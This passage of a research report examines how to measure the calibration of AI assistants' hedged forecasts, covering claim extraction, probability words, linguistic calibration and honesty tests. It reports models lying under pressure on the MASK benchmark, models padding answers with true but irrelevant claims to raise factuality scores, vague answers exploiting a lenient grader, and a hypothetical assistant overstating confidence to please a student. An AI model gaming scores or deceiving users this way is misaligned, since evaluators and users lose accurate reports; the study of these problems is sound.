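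The share of claims marked as true in the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the software split the text, added context and checked the claims. A model that expressed 60% confidence in every claim would look 27 points overconfident under the method with the lowest share and almost perfectly calibrated under the one with the highest.

The effect may be smaller with current models. The checker was a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and its prompt already named the subject of the biography, so a stronger model could often have worked out who "she" was. Wanner and colleagues give examples of changed verdicts but don't count how many were corrections, so the 19% shows that scores are sensitive to context but not how much context improves their accuracy.

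In more recent work, simple extraction errors are rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 (3.2%) that needed more context. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, 11 of 120 passages were split badly. Correcting them changed scores by an average of 0.07 for those 11 passages and 0.006 across all 120. How claims are verified can matter more. In *MedScore* (2025), the verification method greatly changed the factuality scores of medical answers.

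Deciding how finely to split a sentence is harder, because there is no natural place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be broken down as far as "California exists". Trivial claims like this distort measurements of calibration. Suppose an evaluator splits the hiring prediction into three claims: that AI coding tools exist, that software companies hire entry-level workers, and that the tools will cut this hiring significantly. If the evaluator assigns the assistant's 70% confidence to all three, and predictions like the third come true half the time, 83% of the claims will be true on average. The assistant would then look 13 points underconfident, even though it is 20 points overconfident about hiring.

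Repeated claims have a similar effect. When Wanner and colleagues removed duplicates from one method's output, the number of claims per biography fell from 45 to 24 and the score fell from 44.6% to 40.9%.

An evaluator who wants one verdict for a whole sentence has to combine the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) compared fact-checking with and without splitting, and splitting helped most on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide evidence against the third, and checking each part separately avoids this. But the paper describes two incompatible rules for combining the verdicts. In one place the majority decides, and in another a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. For three independent parts that are each 80% likely, the first rule would count the sentence as true 90% of the time, while the second gives the 51% calculated earlier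 for merged predictions. The second rule fits the original sentence better because the sentence asserted all three parts.

Splitting can also leave fragments that are too vague to check. This happened in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) when software forced short claims into six fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. As one remedy, the researchers tried checking each part again with the full claim as context, which is close to what DnDScore does.

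### What happens to predictions

Claimify's first stage would probably discard the hiring prediction. The selection prompt gives "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence with no verifiable content. In a sentence about threatened species, Claimify kept the current threats and deleted the warning that some "may not survive much longer". The human annotators were also told that speculation about the future doesn't count as a factual claim. A high score for leaving out unverifiable content therefore partly reflects how reliably a system discards predictions. Using Claimify unchanged in a calibration test would cause an extreme form of the selection bias described earlier.

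If the sentence did get through, it might lose the word "significantly". One of Metropolitansky and Larson's prompts, used to measure coverage, labels that word unverifiable, and an example in their decomposition prompt shortens "to significantly improve waste management" to "to improve waste management". The same edit would turn the hiring prediction into a claim that hiring will fall by any amount. In the invented example from the arithmetic section, replacing the 5% threshold with a fall of any size raises the frequency from 69% to 84%.

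Relative deadlines can also lead an extraction system to drop a sentence. Claimify dropped one saying that solar power could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now", partly because nothing in the text showed when it was written. An evaluator who knows the date of the conversation could easily work out the deadline.

Extraction keeps predictions attributed to other people, but as claims about what those people predicted. In a case study by Microsoft, an answer mentioned experts who thought that Argentina's annual inflation could double to 300%. Claimify extracted the claim that some experts had made this estimate. A fact-checker would mark that claim as true if the experts had made the estimate, regardless of what happened to inflation. To test calibration, an evaluator would first have to decide whether the assistant had endorsed the forecast or only reported it.

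An evaluator needs an event that either happens or doesn't, so "hiring will probably fall" should be stored as two things, the event "hiring will fall" and the probability that "probably" expresses. Removing the hedge without recording the probability would change the claim, because "hiring will probably fall" doesn't entail "hiring will fall". *InFi-Check* (2026), a study of fact-checking, deliberately turns predictions into statements of fact to create examples of errors.

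A selection stage for predictions would look for statements about the future instead of rejecting them. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) used a classifier trained on 6,800 labelled sentences to find sentences about events expected after publication. General language models can also do this, although o3-mini missed or merged some predictions in the test on Kokotajlo's story. Spicer thinks it is inappropriate to give such predictions a Brier score.

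*Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) takes another approach, in which a language model extracts short statements from the true answer to a question and rewrites them in the style of the forecasts to make the two easier to compare. The model sees the forecasts while it does this and is instructed to match their level of abstraction. If hiring fell by 6% and the forecast was for a "significant fall", the model might describe the 6% as a significant fall. It would then be deciding what counts as "significant" after the outcome was known, possibly without anyone noticing.

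### Why precise predictions fail the entailment test

"Hiring will fall significantly" does not entail "hiring will fall by at least 10% by 2028", because the first statement could still be true if hiring fell by 8% or didn't fall until 2029. Better software wouldn't help, since the number and the date aren't in the text. Operationalizing a vague prediction means adding such details, which the entailment test is designed to catch.

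Choosing only claims that pass the test would cause a different problem, because a claim entailed by another must be at least as likely to be true. Extraction could therefore weaken a prediction, for example by dropping "significantly", but not strengthen it. Weaker claims come true more often, which makes an overconfident speaker look better calibrated and an underconfident one look worse.

The next table shows the hiring prediction at each step of a pipeline adapted for forecasts, assuming that the student said they lived in the US and that the conversation took place in December 2026.

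| Step | What changes | Still entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The evaluator keeps the prediction and stores "probably" separately | Yes, if the forecast is taken as an assertion |
| Disambiguation | "In the US" comes from the student's message, and the starting date from the conversation's timestamp | Yes, if readers would agree on both |
| Splitting | "AI coding tools will cut hiring" becomes "hiring will fall" | Yes, but the claim is weaker |
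| Measure and population | "Entry-level hiring" becomes employment of developers aged 22 to 25 | No |
| Threshold | "Significantly" becomes "at least 20%" | No |
| Deadline and baseline | "Over the next few years" becomes a comparison of November 2029 with November 2026 | No |
| Source | Stanford's Canaries dashboard settles the question | No |
| Probability | "Probably" becomes 70% | No |

The result is the headcount question from the beginning of the report. It keeps only two of the assistant's words, "will" and "software". If the evaluator bracketed every addition, as Claimify does with inferred context, almost the whole question would be in brackets.

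The splitting step can distort measured calibration even though it passes the test. The assistant said "probably" about a fall caused by AI tools, and a fall from any cause must be at least as likely. An assistant could, without contradiction, give 70% to the first and 85% to the second. If the evaluator grades the second claim at 70%, the assistant will look underconfident even if both of its probabilities are right.

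### What could replace the test

Entailment is still a good test for the first three steps, where the evaluator is only supposed to preserve meaning, but the later additions need a different test.

One option is to use agreement among readers as the standard. Claimify already does this to judge whether a sentence is ambiguous, but it relies on a language model to guess what readers would think, and the share of sentences set aside varied with the model. An evaluator could instead ask real readers, before the outcome is known, which falls in hiring they would call significant. This fits the purpose well because the assistant wrote the sentence for a reader.

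When readers disagree, it is more sensible to score a forecast against each reader's verdict and average the scores than to score it against the average verdict. Suppose hiring falls by 12%, and seven out of ten readers had said that a fall of this size would be significant. Recording the outcome as 0.7 would give a 70% forecast a squared error of zero, as if it had been perfect. Scoring it against each verdict and then averaging gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

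Another option is to use two readings that mark the limits of what the sentence could mean. The sentence should entail the weaker reading, and the stronger reading should entail the sentence. The completeness score in *DecMetrics* (2025) measures something close to the second relationship by estimating whether the extracted claims together support the original text.

Suppose all readers agree that a significant fall must be more than 3% and that anything above 15% is enough. In the invented hiring example, where falls average 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points, 76% of falls are above 3% and 31% are above 15%, so between 31% and 76% count as "significant". An assistant that said "probably", read as 70%, could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. But one that said "almost certainly", read as 95%, would be at least 19 points overconfident wherever the threshold was set between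 those limits. The strictest and loosest readings can therefore sometimes show whether an assistant is overconfident without an exact threshold. This works less well when the measure, population and cause are also uncertain, because each needs its own limits and the range quickly becomes too wide.

The evaluator could also ask the model to confirm the precise version of its claim. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), the model set a timeframe for each forecast as it made it in February 2024, and an automated fact-checker looked up the outcomes in October. Asking for precise terms at the start works for new forecasts, but a model asked about a sentence it has already written could choose terms that suit its stated confidence, or accept any reasonable version it is shown. An evaluator can check for the second problem by offering thresholds of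 5%, 10% and 20% in separate conversations. If the model confirms all three as what it meant, the evaluator can't use its answers to choose a threshold.

Finally, Claimify's context test could be adapted to the added details. A detail matters only if another fair choice would have changed whether the prediction came true. For example, if hiring falls by 30%, it makes no difference whether the threshold was 5% or 20%.

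The evaluator should score every prediction under both thresholds, not only those where the thresholds agree. In the hiring example, they agree in 47% of cases, when the fall is below 5% or above 20%. Only 34% of those cases are falls above 20%, so scoring only the cases where the thresholds agree would make "probably" look 36 points overconfident, even though it is almost perfectly calibrated with the 5% threshold. The evaluator should also report that the choice of threshold decided the outcome in the other 53% of cases.

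## Experiments on hedged and imprecise answers

An assistant that is unsure whether AI coding tools will cut hiring by 20% can hedge by adding a word such as "probably" or by making a less precise claim, such as "hiring will fall". Both make the answer harder to evaluate, because words like "probably" have no agreed numerical value and a less precise claim is more likely to come true whatever the assistant knows.

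### What people take the words to mean

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, took this to mean a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, he proposed fixed values for such words, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points.

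Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA's plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The author of that phrase reportedly meant about 25%, but Kennedy took it as more encouraging, and the invasion failed. At a more recent forecasting workshop, participants' interpretations of "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

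Fixed values for probability words, like Kent's, work only if writers and readers both use them. People who ask an assistant about a computer science degree don't have a list of these values, so an evaluator has to find out how they interpret the words and how the model uses them.

### What models take the words to mean

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others nearly even odds, so an evaluator who scored it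 as 37% would be using a number that few readers have in mind.

Evaluators can also change the probability a statement implies by rewriting "unlikely" as "likely not". People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. If "likely" means 70%, for example, "unlikely" means 15%, so "hiring is unlikely to recover" implies an 85% chance that it won't. Rewriting this as "hiring will likely not recover" would lower that chance by 15 points, to 70%. For the models, the two words add up to about 96%, so the same edit would lower it by only about 4 points.

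The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering 50% every time.

These tests show how models define the words, but a model could define "likely" as 75% and still use it for claims that are right half the time. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models use the words. They told models to include expressions of uncertainty in their answers to exam-style questions, then fitted a number to each expression to best predict which answers were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted number was zero for "likely" and 0.355 for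 "very likely", which people put at 0.853.

Those figures are probably rescaled values rather than success rates. All eleven values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31, allowing for rounding, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Stretching two-decimal values that span 0.31 to fill the whole scale would produce this pattern. If GPT-4o's "absolutely certain" answers were always right, undoing the stretch would put "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 80%, close to the human figures of 66% and 85%. "I think" would then be the exception, at 91% for GPT-4o and 63% for people.

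The paper has better evidence that the numbers people assign to hedging words don't transfer reliably to models. On a set of school maths problems, using those numbers to convert GPT-4o's wording ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the fitted values raised this to about 60%. But all the questions had known answers, so the study can't show what probability to assign to "probably" in a prediction about hiring.

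*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to choose hedging phrases according to how people usually interpret them. This could make an assistant's "probably" easier to interpret, though individual readers' interpretations would still differ from the average.

### Reading "probably" as 60% or 80%

Both 60% and 80% are reasonable readings of "probably". The table applies them to the invented hiring example, in which the average fall is 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

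| What counts as true | Frequency | If "probably" is 60% | If "probably" is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall | 84% | 24 points too low | 4 points too low |
| A fall of more than 5% | 69% | 9 points too low | 11 points too high |
| A fall of more than 10% | 50% | 10 points too high | 30 points too high |
| A fall of more than 20% | 16% | 44 points too high | 64 points too high |

With a threshold of 5%, the assistant looks either underconfident or overconfident, depending on the interpretation used. With a threshold of 10%, the calibration part of the Brier score is either 0.01 or 0.09, again depending on the interpretation.

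The two choices can also affect the score in similar ways. Reading "probably" as 80% with the 5% threshold makes the assistant look about as overconfident as reading it as 60% with the 10% threshold. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell whether the assistant exaggerated its confidence or the size of the fall.

Averaging users' readings of a hedged answer can hide their disagreement. Suppose half of an assistant's users take "probably" to mean 60%, the other half take it to mean 80%, and 70% of the claims come true. The average reading is 70%, which is perfectly calibrated, but every user is off by 10 points.

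### Calibration through a reader

The MITRE researchers dealt with this by asking readers what probability a text implied. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made the reader part of the definition of calibration. Someone reads a model's text, later meets a related question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The model is calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. In the simplest version, this means that

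$$\Pr(\text{reader's top answer is right}\mid\text{reader gives it probability }\beta)=\beta$$

for every value of β. Their example is a doctor who reads a case report written by a model and then has to decide which condition the patient has. If the report leads doctors to put 60% on their preferred diagnosis, that diagnosis should be right in 60% of such cases.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, in two steps:

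1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model summarizes them in one paragraph that states confidence according to how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary gives both with matching confidence. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly.
2. Llama writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to answer a trivia question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer.

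The model scores −0.11 when a reader puts 90% on the right answer, −0.51 at 60%, and −3.0 at 5%. The score therefore heavily penalizes both confident errors and answers that leave the reader with no idea. Measuring calibration alone wouldn't discourage such unhelpful answers, since uninformative forecasts can be perfectly calibrated.

On new trivia questions, the trained model had significantly lower calibration error than the same base model trained only to be factual, and its accuracy was as good or better. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. The trained model's calibration error was also comparable to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 got many more answers right.

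The result is weaker evidence about words such as "probably" than it may seem, because many of the model's confidence statements were percentages. In a further test on biographies, the researchers needed a number for each verbal hedge so they could score individual claims. They gave another model a short list of phrases with values from a 1990 study and let it estimate the rest. The test therefore relied on an official numerical reading of each hedge, which the definition avoids.

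### What the reader solves and what the reader adds

With this approach, the evaluator doesn't have to decide what "probably" or "significantly" means. After reading the hiring answer, people can give their probabilities for a fall of more than 5% and a fall of more than 20%. If they say 75% and 35%, as in the earlier example, their probabilities are too high by 6 and 19 points. These are errors in what the answer led people to believe, so they are closer to what matters to a user than an error based on the evaluator's own threshold.

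The two errors also show that the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator asks. Band and colleagues took their questions from existing quizzes and suggest that future work use questions more like those people face in real decisions. For the student, one such question might be how likely a graduate is to find a programming job within six months, which the answer doesn't mention.

Results also depend on the reader. Suppose some readers distrust AI and take 10 points off every percentage it gives. A model trained on those readers' interpretations would learn to output "80%" for claims that come true 70% of the time. It would be calibrated for them but would mislead anyone who took the number at face value. People also adjust the confidence they express to suit their audience, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) discusses why they may do so strategically.

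Readers' prior knowledge is another difficulty. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore it, but that is harder for a question about the job market than for obscure trivia, especially when the text gives no threshold.

Simulated readers are cheap but may agree with each other too much, which could make an ambiguous sentence look clear. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the numbers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for probability words varied less than people's. For "highly likely" and a few other phrases, the models in some cases gave the same number every time.

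In later work, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, without a reader to interpret their answers. This improved calibration and was about 20 times faster than estimating confidence from repeated answers. The score can replace "probably", but a 7 after "AI tools will cut hiring significantly" still doesn't define how large a cut counts as significant. LACIE, a 2024 method described in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), instead trains a speaker model according to how a simulated listener interprets its confidence.

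*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedged answer as the distribution of probabilities that readers might take from it. The system estimates this distribution with a panel of language models, shifts its average to match the accuracy of past answers, and rewrites the answer with hedges that produce roughly the new distribution. This improved calibration by up to 58% across five open-weight models.

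Yeh and colleagues also propose a new score, which measures how much the truth would surprise readers and gives more weight to surprises when readers agree. The score is not proper, because someone who tried to minimize it would learn to sound too cautious. If nearly all readers agree on a probability *μ*, the score approaches (1 − *μ*)/(2*μ*) when the answer is right and *μ*/(2(1 − *μ*)) when it is wrong. For answers that are right 80% of the time, wording that readers take as 80% has an average score of 0.50, while wording they take as 67% has an average of 0.40. Yeh and colleagues adjust confidence by a separate method, so the calibration gains don't depend on this score.

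### Making the claim less precise

Instead of using a probability word, a model can express uncertainty by giving a less precise answer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a way to choose how much less precise the answer should be. Their example is the question "When did Brexit happen?"

The method samples many answers from a model and groups those that mean the same thing. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 answers are 2020, 30 are 2016 and 20 are 2019. The method starts with the most common answer, 2020, and adds similar ones until the set covers a target share of the samples. It adds 2019 before 2016, even though 2016 is more common, because 2019 is closer to 2020 and the pair is easier to describe. A language model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others. With a target of 70%, the claim could be "in 2019 or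 2020", while a target of 100% would require it to cover 2016 as well.

To choose the target, the researchers use questions with known answers. They pick a maximum error rate *ε* and a small probability *α* that the guarantee fails, then look for targets *λ* that satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\text{error rate}(\lambda)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee covers the average over new questions of the same kind, not each individual claim. Assuming that new questions will be of the same kind is reasonable for trivia, where the evaluator can split one set of questions at random. For predictions, the known cases come from the past, and a recession or a new generation of AI tools could make the next few years very different.

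Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Accuracy rose as the claims became less precise. On the half of the questions held back for testing, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the lower limit, so the claims weren't much vaguer than the guarantee required. The same happened on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches. Telling the model to be less specific worked worse, because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever level of confidence the researchers asked for.

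The paper says its small model is more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. That comparison is unfair because GPT-4o had to give the specific answer, while the small model got credit for a correct generalization. GPT-4o also wrote the less precise versions.

### Higher accuracy from saying less

The grader in this experiment had instructions never to mark an answer wrong for being too general. If the right answer was "Lion", it accepted "Living thing" and even "Something". For the author of *The Great Gatsby*, it accepted "Somebody wrote it". A model could therefore get nearly every question right without knowing anything, as long as it didn't say "I don't know", which the grader counted as not attempting an answer.

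The same grader gives no credit for probability words like "may". If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children, the grader marks "Each of them has a girl's name" as correct. It marks an answer that a child may be named James as wrong, just as if the model had been certain. A model trained on these grades would learn to hedge by being imprecise and to stop using probability words.

Making less precise claims can raise a model's accuracy, even when nobody intends it. In Band and colleagues' biography test, the model that had completed only the first training step was more accurate than the one trained to be factual. The researchers attribute this to the first model making more claims that were less precise but still objective and correct.

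Jiang and colleagues defend imprecision as a normal way to express uncertainty. They treat every claim as a set of possible worlds, any of which the speaker thinks could be the real one. A precise claim allows few worlds, a less precise claim allows more, and declining to answer allows all of them. On this view, a speaker who knows only an event's decade should say only that.

Unwarranted precision can also be costly. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which credited the James Webb telescope in a demonstration with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after the demonstration. Without the words "very first", Bard's sentence would have been true and still informative.

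Imprecision can protect a speaker from ever being wrong, like the pundit's "could get elected". At one confidence level, Jiang and colleagues' trained rewriter turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into "born in the year 1994", which is a useful answer that could be false. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which can't be checked because nobody could say which birthdays it excludes.

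Both sides are right about different sentences. "In 2019 or 2020" is imprecise but has clear limits, so an evaluator can check it without adding anything. "Not a typical birthdate" has no clear limits, and neither does "significantly". A claim of the first kind can express uncertainty and still fail. With the second kind, the speaker can decide afterwards what would have counted as failure. (Whether that is dishonest depends partly on what the speaker believed.)

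Calibration doesn't determine how precise an assistant should be. In the hiring example, "an 84% chance of a fall" and "a 16% chance of a fall above 20%" are both perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who wants specific answers has to reward specificity separately.

### Scores that reward specificity

Goren and colleagues measure how much a claim says by how many things it rules out. For a claim about a person, they count the people in the Wikidata database who fit it and calculate

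$$I=1-\frac{\log(\text{people who fit the claim})}{\log(\text{all people in the database})}.$$

"Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28, while "is a person" scores zero.

One method splits an answer into claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes several versions, each less specific than the last, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also removes detail. On biographies by GPT-5.2, the error rate was 36% lower than when the system deleted doubtful claims, averaged over comparable levels of detail. Across five models, the average improvement was 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. The improvement was smaller, about 7 to 8%, when compared with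 letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely.

Reporting detail and errors separately shows when a model has become more accurate by saying less, but it doesn't determine how much detail to give up for one fewer error. A combined score that gives each true claim points for its information and each false claim nothing rewards exaggeration. No database lists future events, so suppose the information in a hiring claim is −log₂ of its probability, in bits.

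| Claim | Chance of being true | Bits if true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring will fall | 84% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| It will fall by more than 5% | 69% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| It will fall by more than 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| It will fall by more than 20% | 16% | 2.66 | 0.42 |

The best claim under this rule has a 37% chance of being true. In this example, it is the claim that the fall will be more than about 13%. An assistant that learned to answer this way would make claims without hedging and be wrong 63% of the time.

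A better rule compares the assistant's probability *p* with a baseline forecast *b*. The score is log₂(*p*/*b*) if the event happens and log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) if it doesn't. "Something will happen" scores zero because the baseline also gives it a probability of 100%. A specific claim scores above zero on average only if the assistant's probability is more accurate than the baseline's. If the baseline gives a 50% chance to a fall of more than 10%, and the assistant correctly puts the chance at 80%, it gains an average of 0.28 bits per claim.

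The baseline has to reflect what the field already expects. If the baseline gave a 50% chance to any fall at all, an assistant could gain 0.37 bits by repeating the 84% that everyone in the field expects, which is more than it gets for real insight in the previous example.

Specific claims can also be irrelevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes models that learned to pad their answers with general statements that were true but barely related to the question. This raised the scores for accuracy and detail, but in one version the answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was still 23 points higher than before training. Such a reward must be weighted heavily enough to prevent padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a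 method whose relevance term contributed little, and its reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims. Another method in the comparison rewarded brevity instead.

Padding an answer with vague but true claims can raise a model's score when the evaluator scores whatever claims the model chooses to make. Padding helps much less if the evaluator fixes the questions first and asks readers to answer them from the text, as Band and colleagues did. Suppose readers start at 50% for a market fall of more than 5%, which happens 69% of the time. An answer that moves them to 69% improves their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. A fact-checker would mark "The market will continue to evolve" true, but it leaves readers at 50%, so their score doesn't improve. The evaluator still has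 to choose questions that matter to the user, and an assistant that knew the questions in advance could tailor its answers to them.

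## Comparing what a model says with what it reports believing

Suppose employment of young developers has fallen by 12% by November 2029, so the headcount question, with its 20% threshold, resolves false. The assistant may have expected a fall of more than 20% and been wrong. It may have meant a fall of about 10%, in which case the evaluator misread it. Or it may have expected hardly any fall and said "probably" anyway, perhaps because the student seemed to want a reason to change course. Only the last case is dishonest, but the employment figures are the same in all three, so they can't be used to identify it.

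### Honesty and truthfulness

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so the benchmark treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent.

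Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it's a yes-or-no question. Another language model works out which answer each reply implies, and a program compares the answers. The benchmark records a non-committal reply to the pressure prompt as an evasion, not a lie. If the model's neutral answers conflict, the benchmark records that it has no belief, which also doesn't count as a lie.

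In the March 2025 results, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied least often, in 13.1% of cases, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. In the other 73%, it was evasive or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest most often, in 47.6% of cases, so the ranking depends on whether the score counts honest answers or only the absence of lies.

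In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) prefer a standard that doesn't depend on beliefs. In their terms, an honest system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one avoids saying false things, whatever it believes. They prefer truthfulness partly because evaluators may be unable to tell what a system believes. They also describe a problem they call "strategic delusion": if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

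No system can avoid every error, so "Truthful AI" proposes penalizing only "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had and what AI could do at the time, but not on why the system made the statement.

Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators check a claim about the weather on a day next year against their own estimate. For a question on which informed people disagree, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they would penalize overconfident statements and allow cautious ones. For the hiring prediction, evaluators can estimate the fall in headcount from past data, but whether AI tools will cause it is closer to the minimum-wage question.

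The next table applies both standards to the assistant's "probably", read as 70%, assuming that everyone agrees on the 20% threshold.

| Assistant's own probability | Probability the evidence supported | Honest? | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | yes | no |
| 70% | 30% | yes | yes, if it could have known better |
| 30% | 70% | no | no |
| 30% | 30% | no | yes, if it could have known better |

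The table leaves out what happened to hiring because a single failed forecast at 70% can't answer either question. To answer them, the evaluator needs to know what the assistant believed in December 2026 or what the evidence supported at that time.

### Asking for a probability

The most direct test of honesty is to ask the assistant, in a new conversation, how likely the headcount question is to resolve as true. An answer of 70% would match its prose. If it answers 30%, either the answer or the prose misrepresents its belief, but the evaluator can't tell which from the numbers alone.

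The confidence a model reports may be less reliable than what it says. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal activity can rank a right answer above a wrong one roughly 60 to 80% of the time. The models therefore contain information about their own reliability that is missing from their stated confidence.

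When a model says it is 70% confident, that number may partly reflect how ready it is to give the answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that could later commit to an answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness.

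These findings come mostly from questions with known answers and may not hold for forecasts. The models Bosse and colleagues tested gave forecasts that averaged around 40%, so they were not simply reporting near-certainty. But training affects forecasts too. When Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model with different proper scoring rules, the copies used the probability scale differently. An evaluator could therefore get different "beliefs" from two copies trained on the same events.

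### Comparing the words with repeated answers

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare this with how confident the model sounds. Their score for a single claim is

$$1-|\text{decisiveness}-\text{confidence}|.$$

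Decisiveness is another language model's estimate of the probability a reader would assign to the claim after reading the answer. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. If a model answers that someone was "probably" born in 1961, the decisiveness might be 70%. If 14 of the 20 answers don't contradict that claim, confidence is also 70% and the score is a perfect 1. If only six don't contradict it, confidence is 30% and the score is 0.6.

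To compare models, the researchers average the score so that every level of confidence counts equally. Without special instructions, the five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their repeated answers to a question disagreed. The highest score with instructions to express uncertainty was 0.70.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each set. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

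Both papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that always sounds 50% sure would score 0.75, because its confidence is on average 25 points away from 50%. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore mean only that a model hedges more overall, even if it doesn't hedge more when it is less confident. Other results fit this explanation. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence. In the larger study, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models.

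Duan and colleagues converted two models' hedges into numbers based on how people interpret them. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these numbers still predicted better than chance whether an answer was correct.

The result also depends on how researchers estimate confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on the same text. On maths olympiad problems, the wording of a small DeepSeek reasoning model conveyed 83% confidence on average. Its actual confidence was estimated at 73% by repeated sampling, 76% by a measure based partly on its internal activity, and 91% by a measure based on the probabilities of individual words. The model therefore appeared to overstate its confidence by the first two measures and understate it by the third.

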